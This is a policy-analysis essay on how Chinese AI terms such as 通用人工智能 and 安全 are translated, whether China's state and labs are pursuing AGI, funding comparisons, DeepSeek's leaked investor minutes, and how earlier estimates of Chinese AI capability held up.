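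Foreign coverage relied on the "AGI" translation. Ben Jiang and Coco Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about AGI, which they described as a more powerful version of current AI. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* included the question "Is Xi a Doomer?" Irene thought that Chinese officials had apparently embraced AGI wholesale, and found the term in earlier official sources. A state prosecutors' newspaper had discussed in 2019 who would be criminally liable for the acts of "AGI robots", and Beijing's city government had begun funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021. Translating the term as "AGI" therefore made the same sentence evidence of both an ambition to build AGI and a fear of it. If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI", the sentence could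 be about ChatGPT, released five months earlier.

*People's Daily* later explained the term in an article whose title repeats the Politburo's words, 重视通用人工智能发展. According to the definition Chan quotes from it, specialised AI (专用人工智能) can complete only specific tasks with a particular set of algorithms, whereas general AI can take in text, images and speech, recall related experience when given a new task, and solve the problem creatively. Chan concludes that the term meant something more like general-purpose AI. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025), a staged debate about whether China is racing to AGI, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the article described the technology as still in its early stages.

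They are probably right about the contrast the newspaper wanted to draw, but its definition includes a phrase that suggests AGI. In the article, general AI is "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能) and can generalise as people do. In Chinese technical writing, "strong AI" may simply be a name for AGI. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts "AGI" in brackets straight after the Chinese term. One of its co-authors is Gao Wen, a scientist who has briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Heide notes that another state newspaper, *Economic Daily*, defined the Politburo's term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition also describes much more than software with many uses.

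Neither newspaper wrote that the machine would match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The best reading may be that officials meant a broad and somewhat human-like AI, without deciding how close to human it had to be.

### The 2026 Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI, software agents, robots and groups of machines that work together. The same sentence ends with the clause about exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

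In 2026 a LessWrong user quoted the sentence in a post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The translation in the post used "general artificial intelligence", but the title used "AGI". The user found the clause concerning but thought the drafters probably didn't understand what AGI meant, because they gave it less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

A commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and cited an article arguing that the 2017 plan did not make AGI a goal. The commenter found the article's case for the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence" compelling, and added that even the English words "artificial general intelligence" don't by themselves imply a machine better than people at everything. The original poster immediately accepted the correction.

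After speaking to the person who first pointed out the clause, the poster made a better argument. The 2017 document was not a five-year plan. Five-year plans set top-level priorities, which usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so a clause in one commits state resources in a way that the earlier phrase did not. The commenter then conceded that the term is ambiguous and could refer to something like AGI, but would not conclude that it did from a machine translation alone.

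The poster's point about promotions is institutional knowledge that the first version of the argument lacked. It helps show how much the clause matters but not what it means, because provincial leaders would have the same reason to pursue general-purpose AI.

The date of the clause gives the AGI reading some support. In April 2023 a system that could handle text, images and speech was still a novelty, so the Politburo could sensibly call for its development. By March 2026 Chinese companies were selling such systems, and it would be a little odd for a national plan to propose exploring how to get them. But 发展路径 can mean a path for developing something that already exists, such as an industry, as well as a path towards something new. Translating it as "paths towards" instead of "development paths for" is therefore a second choice that favours AGI. Johanna Costigan, the DigiChina contributor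 who thinks officials see the goal as worthwhile but not urgent, takes the term translated as AGI to mean general-purpose AI.

### Why specialists disagree

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published two views of the term. According to a translator's note in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a translated interview with a leading Chinese AI scientist, both translations are acceptable but "general purpose AI" is preferable, because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, whereas "AGI" implies one that resembles human cognition.

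CSET's William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang disagree. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. According to them, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI". The translator's note cites a 2022 report by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues for a fuller discussion.

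The translator's general rule fits the interview badly. Zhu wants China to try several routes to general AI, including modeling human cognition. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which, according to the Jamestown Foundation, works on agents with core human cognitive abilities. When Zhu uses the term, "AGI" may well be the better translation, even if most Chinese writers mean something else by it.

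Hannas and Chang's case is strongest for scientific papers. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, gives the English phrase and the acronym after the Chinese term. But officials can use a scientific term more loosely. Chan found that "AI" and "AGI" seemed almost interchangeable in some local-government documents, since officials promised the same support for computing, data and applications under either name. Hannas and Chang also infer that both countries are "talking the same endgame", but shared vocabulary can't establish that the two countries have the same aims.

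Chinese scholars also debate the word. In a 2024 article, Yan Hongxiu considers whether *tong* ("general") here marks a contrast with specialised AI or refers to a likeness to human intelligence. Liu Yongmou, also in 2024, observes that technical writers have no consistent definition of the term or agreed way to measure what it describes. A Chinese official who uses the term may therefore not have settled on either English meaning.

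### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security and in the names of standards for children's toys. People who write about AI risk in English usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from the system itself and "security" to mean protection against spies, hackers and hostile states.

Soon after DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan came out, the cryptographer Wei Dai compared part of it with the Chinese in a comment on fortyeridania's LessWrong post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). Dai's main complaint was that the translators had always written "security" in the section on supervising AI instead of working out the meaning from the context. Dai then retranslated the section.

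*Anquan* appears eight times in the Chinese section, including its heading. Dai translated it as "security" when it referred to AI's effect on the nation and as "cybersecurity" in the two references to networks. Dai used "safety" or "safe" in the heading, "Establish an AI safety supervision and evaluation system", and for an early-warning mechanism, certification and the aim of keeping AI's development controllable. Dai used "safety and security" for the protection system made up of people, technology and equipment.

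That makes the section look far more relevant to people worried about dangerous AI, and most of Dai's choices seem sensible. But the effects the section lists for officials to watch are jobs in the short term and social ethics in the long term. "Safety" is a fair translation there, but the section is not a policy on loss of control.

Elsewhere in the plan, DigiChina's translators used both words, writing "safe, reliable, and controllable" in the opening part and "secure and controllable" for applications later on. They translated one of the plan's targets for 2025 as "AI security assessment and control capabilities" (人工智能安全评估和管控能力). The same Chinese could be translated with "safety" instead of "security", and the target could then be read as a programme to test and contain dangerous AI.

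Readers can just as easily mistake safety research for security research. The paper by Liu and colleagues has "security risks" in its official English title, so someone scanning a list of titles might take it for a study of hacking, but most English-speaking researchers would call its subject AI safety. According to the Chinese abstract, the risks come from uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control, and the remedies include giving AGI human values.

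Xi used *anquan* in April 2025 at a Politburo study session on AI. According to the official Chinese account, he asked for AI to develop in a direction that is 有益、安全、公平, and CSET translated the middle word, *anquan*, as "safe". "Beneficial, safe and fair" is natural English, but the phrase doesn't show whether Xi was thinking of accidents, foreign attacks or political stability.

### The puzzle of "robot alienation"

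The 2017 plan's section on laws and ethics calls for more research on major problems shared by countries, such as *jiqiren yihua* (机器人异化) and safety supervision. DigiChina's translators rendered *jiqiren yihua* as "robot alienation". When Dai quoted their translation, the AI safety researcher David Krueger asked what the phrase meant.

Dai explained that the characters of *yihua* (异化) literally mean "different" or "abnormal" and "transform", and that Chinese writers typically use the word for Marx's theory of alienation. A search for the whole phrase found little besides the plan. Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots that develop alien or unaligned values. Krueger passed on a friend's speculation that the phrase referred to the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots.

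Dai's reading would mean that the State Council was treating misaligned machines as an international problem in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, while the reading from Krueger's friend would mean it was expressing a familiar concern about work. The context slightly favours Dai, because the phrase appears next to safety supervision in a passage on global governance, and the plan covers lost jobs in a separate section on retraining. Dai's guess is also compatible with Marx's theory of alienation, in which what workers make comes to confront them as a hostile power, an idea close to that of a machine escaping its makers. But the drafters didn't define the phrase, so it can't support a claim about what Chinese leaders feared.

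### Tests for an ambiguous term

The surrounding words are the easiest thing to check. A contrast with "specialised" AI points to general-purpose AI, and a comparison with human cognition points to AGI. The *People's Daily* article has both, so it doesn't clearly support either reading. The context is much clearer in other cases. Nurmamat reported in *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* that *People's Daily* had promised greater efforts to unleash the potential of "artificial general intelligence". The fields expected to benefit were office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology, all of which can use AI well short of AGI. With *anquan*, "national" or "network" in front of the word nearly always means security, while a discussion of a system's own values or motives means safety.

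Later government measures can show how officials understood a phrase. Within weeks of the 2023 Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. They covered computing power, training data and research on algorithms, and the city also showed interest in "intent alignment", or getting a model to do what people mean. Heide read the measures as a clear shift towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind, whereas Chan saw ordinary AI policy. The measures are consistent with both readings, because in 2023 a government would have funded large models whether it wanted useful chatbots or AGI.

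A term's absence from later documents is also limited evidence that officials aren't interested in the subject. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, noted that the readout of the April 2025 session mentioned neither general-purpose AI nor AGI. But it also didn't mention generative AI or large language models, which certainly interested Chinese officials.

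Funding is harder to misread than wording. After the Politburo's sentence, the industry ministry included the disputed term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. If officials planned to build AGI with that many processors, they badly underestimated what it would take. The 2026 clause can be tested the same way as ministries and provinces publish the programmes that carry it out, since a plan to "explore" can lead to a few research grants or to a national computing project.

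The clearest sign that a Chinese source means AGI is the English acronym in the original text. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used it in a 2024 interview when he said "我们目的地是AGI" ("our destination is AGI"). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, used the acronym and defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, which he expected to be followed by superintelligence. Chan quotes both men in Chinese, so readers can see that they used the acronym themselves. In the 2017 plan, "AGI" appears only in translations, although the Chinese original does print "5G" in brackets after the Chinese for fifth-generation mobile networks.

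## Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

The Chinese term for AGI is too ambiguous to show what China is aiming for, so it helps to look at what people there build, pay for and tell investors. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, examined "Way to AGI", a Chinese website whose community claims eight million members. Only two of its hundreds of documents discussed AGI, and much of the rest explained how to make money from chatbots. Qian suggests that anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously should first decide what AGI means and who "China" is.

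A laboratory can want AGI badly and still be content to reach it a year after OpenAI rather than first. A government can also spend heavily on AI without caring about AGI.

### The leadership and the AI+ initiative

The AI+ initiative is probably the best guide to what the central leadership wants. The State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati regards these targets as aspirations meant to guide where officials and companies put their effort. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) overstates the 2030 target by describing it as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. The State Council's figure concerns the uptake of devices and software, which a country could achieve largely with smartphones and chatbots.

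None of this requires AGI, and Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the initiative. He compares it with "Internet+", a 2015 policy for spreading the internet through the economy, and remarks that nobody "won" the internet. In his view, Chinese officials see AI as a powerful tool like the internet and do not expect a sudden take-off. He also thinks many people in China believe the country could catch up quickly even if the United States reached AGI first. His evidence comes from two computer scientists who spoke at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, and a general or a minister might see it differently.

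Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist, told Thompson that Americans ask whether every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem means AGI is close, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers considered current methods a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They added that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The essay does not name the advisers, so the claim about their views is hard to check.

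Since then the legislature has approved the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which has a clause about exploring paths to what can be translated as either AGI or general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, gives a further argument for translating the term as AGI. The plan's next sentence calls for developing "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. If the drafters already had a phrase for the broad models that companies sell today, they presumably meant something else by the other term. This argument is good but not decisive, because large models are only one kind of general-purpose AI and a planner might want to explore others. Qian still does not think the clause shows a race, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

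China's leaders have heard from people who take AGI seriously. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, expects AGI to sense its physical and social surroundings, respond to them and adjust as they change. The official account of that session did not mention AGI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 study of China's industrial policy, concludes that the central government has not yet settled on one approach to AI and is supporting several. That conclusion fits the documents better than the view that China is secretly racing to AGI or the view that it has no interest in AGI.

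### State money and private money

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. Much of the debate was about money. The Skeptic said the state had spent only about $300 million on the "megaproject" that followed its 2017 AI plan, spread across dozens of small research projects.

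The Believer responded by citing the Bank of China, which had just announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The Skeptic replied that this was $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. The Chinese money would also have to cover chips, robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, and state banks are not known for funding ambitious, high-risk projects. Alibaba's plan to spend $52.4 billion over three years was the largest by any private Chinese company, but Amazon had spent more than that in 2024 alone.

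They also disagreed about why no one in China had built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The Believer blamed American export controls. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them across small data centres that were often underused. The Skeptic concluded that China was short of belief in AGI rather than chips. This conclusion is weaker than the chip estimate, because the chips belonged to many firms and local governments, and even an investor certain that AGI was near could not have pooled them.

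The sums have grown since then, according to figures in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

| Measure | ChinaTalk's debate, early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of DeepSeek | $1 billion to $10 billion (an estimate by Forbes) | About $50 billion in its first outside funding round; at least 480 billion yuan (roughly $70 billion) sought in the second |
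| DeepSeek's fundraising | None | A first round of $7 billion, with a state AI fund among the investors (Fan and Li) |
| Central government AI funding | $300 million megaproject | National AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), with matching money from provinces (American Affairs) |
| Capital spending by American technology companies | About $206 billion in 2024 (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) | $650 billion announced for the year (the same three and Meta; Brookings) |

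The Skeptic's claim that Chinese investors would not back an AGI laboratory now looks wrong, although DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put up 40 per cent of the company's first funding round himself, according to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. The claim about the spending gap has held up, since American companies increased their spending in those two years by far more than the total value of China's national AI fund.

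Local governments also spend on AI, and their subsidy rules show what they hope to gain. Many cities issue vouchers that cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million, according to American Affairs. It also pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers can use. A city government that thought the race to AGI mattered most would be unlikely to set its subsidies this way. The industry ministry and its partner agencies have similar priorities. Their January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing sets targets of a thousand industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027, in sectors such as steel and petrochemicals.

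ChinaTalk, Chan and the Wire China essay all stress that China has no Manhattan Project for AGI. This is good evidence about the Chinese government, but Chinese companies could still be racing to build AGI. The American government has no such project either, and American companies are racing with private money.

Chan therefore proposed three signs of a secret state-led race: Beijing would let in as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could get, centralise computing power by taking it from companies such as Alibaba, and stop laboratories from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of these. Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect its own chipmakers, which leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power now in exchange for independence later.

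The third sign has become less clear. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, laboratory leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models, but there were public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would not prove that China was racing to AGI, since a government might also restrict a model because it is a strong hacking tool.

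### The case that the state wants AGI

The Jamestown Foundation argued the opposite in October 2025. It said that AGI had become a top priority for the Party's technology planners, and that commentators who called China's policy pragmatic had set up a false choice between frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI in industry, when the state wants both. In its view, wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, which help pay for frontier research, and that research gives China models that no foreign government can withhold. On this account, the AI+ targets are part of the pursuit of AGI, so they can't count as evidence against it.

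The article's best evidence is local. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and the city's official measures in 2023 included "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径) through robots and brain-inspired systems. A software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI centre in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of AGI that it wanted researchers to work on, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Some of this may be relabelling, but AGI is more than a slogan at the Beijing institute, which has worked on machines with human cognitive abilities since before ChatGPT.

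The article's national evidence is much weaker. It quotes a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry, which told officials to "coordinate the layout of general large models and industry-specific large models", and concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". The Chinese phrase is 通用大模型, or "general-purpose large models", which the Five-Year Plan lists separately from AGI. It describes products like DeepSeek's chatbot, and none of the phrases quoted from the meeting contains the Chinese term for AGI. Qian's reading of the 2026 plan depends on "general-purpose large models" and "AGI" meaning different things, so anyone who accepts it has to reject this piece of Jamestown's evidence.

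Its treatment of AI+ has the same problem. The State Council urged companies to become "AI-native enterprises" (智能原生企业), but the claim that such firms would have "operating logics rooted in general intelligence" is the article's own addition. Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity" concerned AI as a whole. The article also treats Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty as a sign that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Wu runs a private company that sells AI, and in 2025 he had good commercial reasons to say so.

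The article translates 通用人工智能 inconsistently, which affects its argument. The term appears in the names of competitions held in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, where the article translates it as "General Artificial Intelligence". When the article describes the direction of policy, it translates the same term as "AGI". The competitions were for applications, and Anhui's drew more than 300 teams, so "general AI" was probably the right translation there. Using it throughout would have made several of the article's claims much less dramatic.

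William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET have a better argument for linking everyday uses of AI with AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025) describes Chinese support for embodied AI (AI that controls robots, drones and other machines) as both a commercial policy and a route to AGI. A CSET study of Wuhan found developers who hoped that running AI across a whole city would give it reliable data about every human activity. They hoped this would help AGI emerge, and that AGI would then improve the city's services further.

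Under this theory, almost any use of AI can count as evidence of an AGI programme. Stronger evidence would be spending to feed data from those uses back into the training of ever more general models, particularly where that brings no commercial return. CSET also describes the developers' hope, but the officials who approve the projects may only want better traffic and cheaper hospitals.

### What the laboratories want

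The evidence for an interest in AGI is much stronger for companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called AGI his company's destination since 2024. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, says the company was founded to find out what AGI is, not to make money. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he wanted to make a moonshot at AGI, which he once called the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of the 1930s. Wu has said AGI could do more than 80 per cent of what people can do and would create the world's largest industry.

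Other Chinese technology leaders are skeptical of pursuing AGI or have given up on it. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it. 01.AI, the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, stopped competing to build the largest models. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans.

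Founders have reasons to talk up AGI when they are raising money, and Zhang gave one of his interviews shortly before Zhipu went public. But the sceptics' usual reply that this is all marketing has become harder to defend as the companies have kept telling different audiences that they are pursuing AGI. Martin Chorzempa, the economist who considers himself an outlier on this question, told Thompson that Moonshot describes its goal as AGI and globalisation, and that other laboratories talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

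The most detailed evidence is a set of minutes, leaked in July, from a four-hour meeting Liang held with investors in May 2026. Neither DeepSeek nor Bloomberg has confirmed them, but there is some reason to think they are real. Liang was reportedly so annoyed by the leak that he suspended DeepSeek's next funding round, and Bloomberg had separately reported that he told investors he was pursuing AGI and would put research ahead of quick commercial returns.

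According to the translation in The Low Down, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek builds each model primarily for its own staff, who use it to develop the next one faster. He called this the fastest route to AGI. He thought progress could become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research, but he did not expect a sudden threshold. Dario Amodei could describe Anthropic in much the same way, so at least one leading Chinese laboratory shares the American idea of how AGI will arrive.

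Liang sounded much less interested in reaching AGI first. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he expects the United States to stay ahead in capability for now, while China drives down the price of intelligence as it did with manufactured goods. His researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves. He may believe that relaxed people do better research, but he also didn't sound hurried. His account fits Chorzempa's description of Chinese laboratories as fast followers. At the January conference in Beijing, Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, argued that once a technical path has been shown to work, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better.

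DeepSeek's fundraising in the spring suggests more urgency. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, trace it to an American model released that season. In 2024, when an interview with Liang was translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company relied on money from his hedge fund and had no plans to raise more. A follower that fears falling too far behind can behave much like a company trying to win. The difference still matters to American companies deciding whether to slow down, because a follower might slow down if they did.

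The investors' motives were mixed. The technology company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund all bought stakes in DeepSeek. Liang told the meeting that the government would not give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk interprets this as an attempt to reassure investors about his finances, not as a literal claim. The state fund's stake gives Beijing an interest in the company that it did not have in 2025. But the fund invested alongside private investors in a company preparing to list its shares, which would be an unusual arrangement for a secret weapons programme.

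### AGI through robots and experience

Many Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI by a different route from the one American laboratories have in mind. Qian found the same plan in statements by company founders, academics and heads of state laboratories. In this plan, a model first learns from images and sound as well as text. It then acquires a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. Next it gets a body, usually a robot, and acts. The results go back into its training, and the process repeats.

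Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, places it in the last of three stages on the way to AGI. Wu's reason is that written data contains only what people have already expressed, so a system that learns from it alone will eventually run out of new things to learn.

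Qian suspects that circumstances have shaped this theory, in which robots matter more than chips. It suits Chinese laboratories, which are short of chips but have plenty of robot factories nearby. It also suits officials, who want machines to replace a shrinking workforce. Scientists at state laboratories have learned to describe AGI research in the language of AI+, so a ministry can fund a robotics grant as industrial policy while the professor who receives it uses it to pursue AGI. Analysts will miss the professor's aims if they read only the grant announcement, and will exaggerate the ministry's interest in AGI if they read only the professor's lectures.

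The scheme also implies a slower timetable, because robots, unlike software, have to gather experience in real time. Qian expects that if Beijing ever decided to race, it would fund something other than the purely digital superintelligence that American laboratories are trying to build.

Liang disagrees. In the leaked minutes he dismissed world models as "irrelevant" to higher levels of intelligence and expected AI to solve robotics after learning to improve itself. So DeepSeek, the Chinese lab most openly devoted to AGI, is also one of the closest to American thinking about it, and Qian's finding applies better to China's scientists than to DeepSeek.

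Qian also warns against relying on searches for the word "AGI" in Chinese documents. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published work on a system that collects records of its own tool use and trains on them. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. An American analyst would call both of these steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. These examples don't prove that either organisation was aiming at AGI, since automating programmers' work saves money whatever a company believes about the future.

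That reticence is fading. In 2025 Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that China's AI community cared less than its American counterpart about AGI timelines and self-improvement. By September 2026 Thompson was reporting a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without people. In November jacquesthibs noted that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The sceptics' description of Chinese laboratories was fair in early 2025 but is now out of date.

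### The forecast that China would wake up

AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, makes a testable prediction about China. In the section "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the country's leader gives up his suspicion of software companies and commits fully to AGI. He begins to nationalise AI research, and the laboratories have to share what they know. Over the following year, their best researchers merge into one group led by "DeepCent", a fictional company. The state builds the group an enormous data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station and sends more than 80 per cent of new AI chips there.

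The background to this story was about right. In 2026 China had an impressive laboratory that was short of chips and roughly half a year behind the Americans, though a well-informed reader could have guessed this in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. The date was also fairly good, if "waking up" only means paying more attention. The Five-Year Plan and DeepSeek's fundraising came in the first half of 2026, and at about the same time Chinese policymakers became alarmed by what the newest models could do to computer networks.

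The scenario's central prediction failed, as nobody has reported a merger of laboratories or a national AGI site. Liang complained to his investors in May that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models and spreading resources thin, and he expected competition to reduce them to three or four. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes. In the scenario, nearly all new chips would have gone to a company like Liang's. He also said that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", so it was relying partly on the grey market at a time when, in the scenario, the state would have been building such a company the largest data centre in the world.

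A secret programme of this kind would have been hard to hide. Moving a country's best AI researchers to a guarded site would leave gaps in conference programmes and company staff lists, and Chinese laboratories have gone on publishing papers and releasing models. Any detailed scenario gets some details wrong, but this mistake concerns how the Chinese state works. The forecasters had China's leader respond to an AGI race by nationalising the laboratories, whereas the state bought a minority stake in one of them and subsidised nearly everyone.

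The forecast could still come true, but later than predicted. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would change its mind if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their tone in public. The tone has shifted somewhat since then, mostly among companies, and much more money has arrived, but resources remain spread across rival firms and provinces. Some Chinese readers thought the forecasters had been slow to notice what was happening. The blogger Liu Pangpang summarised the scenario on Tencent's news site within days of its publication. In response to the line about China waking up in mid-2026, Liu asked, with a smiling emoji, whether the country hadn't already woken up.

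## Estimates of Chinese AI capability and how they turned out

Capability is easier to check than intention, because anyone can run two models and compare them. Even so, some estimates of Chinese AI capability have been too high and others too low, sometimes within the same month.

After the State Council published its AI plan in 2017, many Americans decided that China was about to take the lead. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) still described this as the conventional wisdom. The article was about Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, who thought people were exaggerating China's strength.

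### Ding's index of 2018

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) scored each country from 0 to 100 by its share of the world's AI resources, averaging four "drivers" of AI development with equal weight. China scored 17 and the United States 33.

| Driver | What Ding counted | China (% of world) | United States (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market share; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
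| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI firms; two measures of investment in them | 25.9 | 41.1 |

Readers could use the index to test a popular argument of the time, that data would decide the contest and China had the most. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries' scores to be equal (his figures give about five). Some of his inputs were uncertain. For example, he used an estimate that Chinese AI firms had raised $2.6 billion, while another source he cited put the figure at $9.6 billion. Using that source's figures for both countries raises China's score only to about 19, so the choice of source doesn't change the ranking.

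Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) treated Ding's index as a measure of quality. Ding had invited this reading by writing that China's capabilities were about half of America's, but he had counted phones, experts and money, and had not tested any AI systems. He called the index a first cut and warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

His judgement held up for the next several years, and his finding on hardware has held up longest. He also wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world, a point later estimates often left out. He put China ahead on only one driver, data, which mattered less than its proponents expected. The language models that came to dominate the field were trained mostly on public web text, and the number of phone owners in a country has little bearing on the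 supply of that text.

### "Years, not months"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that regulation could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Ding, Xiao and Toner (2023) replied that Chinese language models were too far behind for this to be a good reason not to regulate.

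They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months"; Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. They also showed that some celebrated models were weaker than they looked. WuDao 2.0, released in Beijing in 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. The search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with simple arithmetic.

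This was a well-supported description of 2023, but it was out of date in under two years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching a given score and the release of the weights of a model that matches it. By that measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

The article also compared Chinese laboratories to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably fall back if the leaders eased off. That comparison has held up better than the estimate in years, partly because a cyclist in a slipstream can stay very close to the front.

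The argument about chips held up best. Ding, Xiao and Toner found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese-made ones, and they expected the shortage of advanced chips to hold Chinese companies back. The companies' founders have complained about the shortage ever since.

Their argument about regulation held up worst. They thought that censorship would force developers to choose between useful chatbots and safe ones, and that draft rules requiring companies to verify the accuracy of their training data could be a serious burden. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. But ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that the controls limited what models would say but didn't ruin their answers to other open-ended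 questions, on which the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reported that censorship didn't put off foreign users either.

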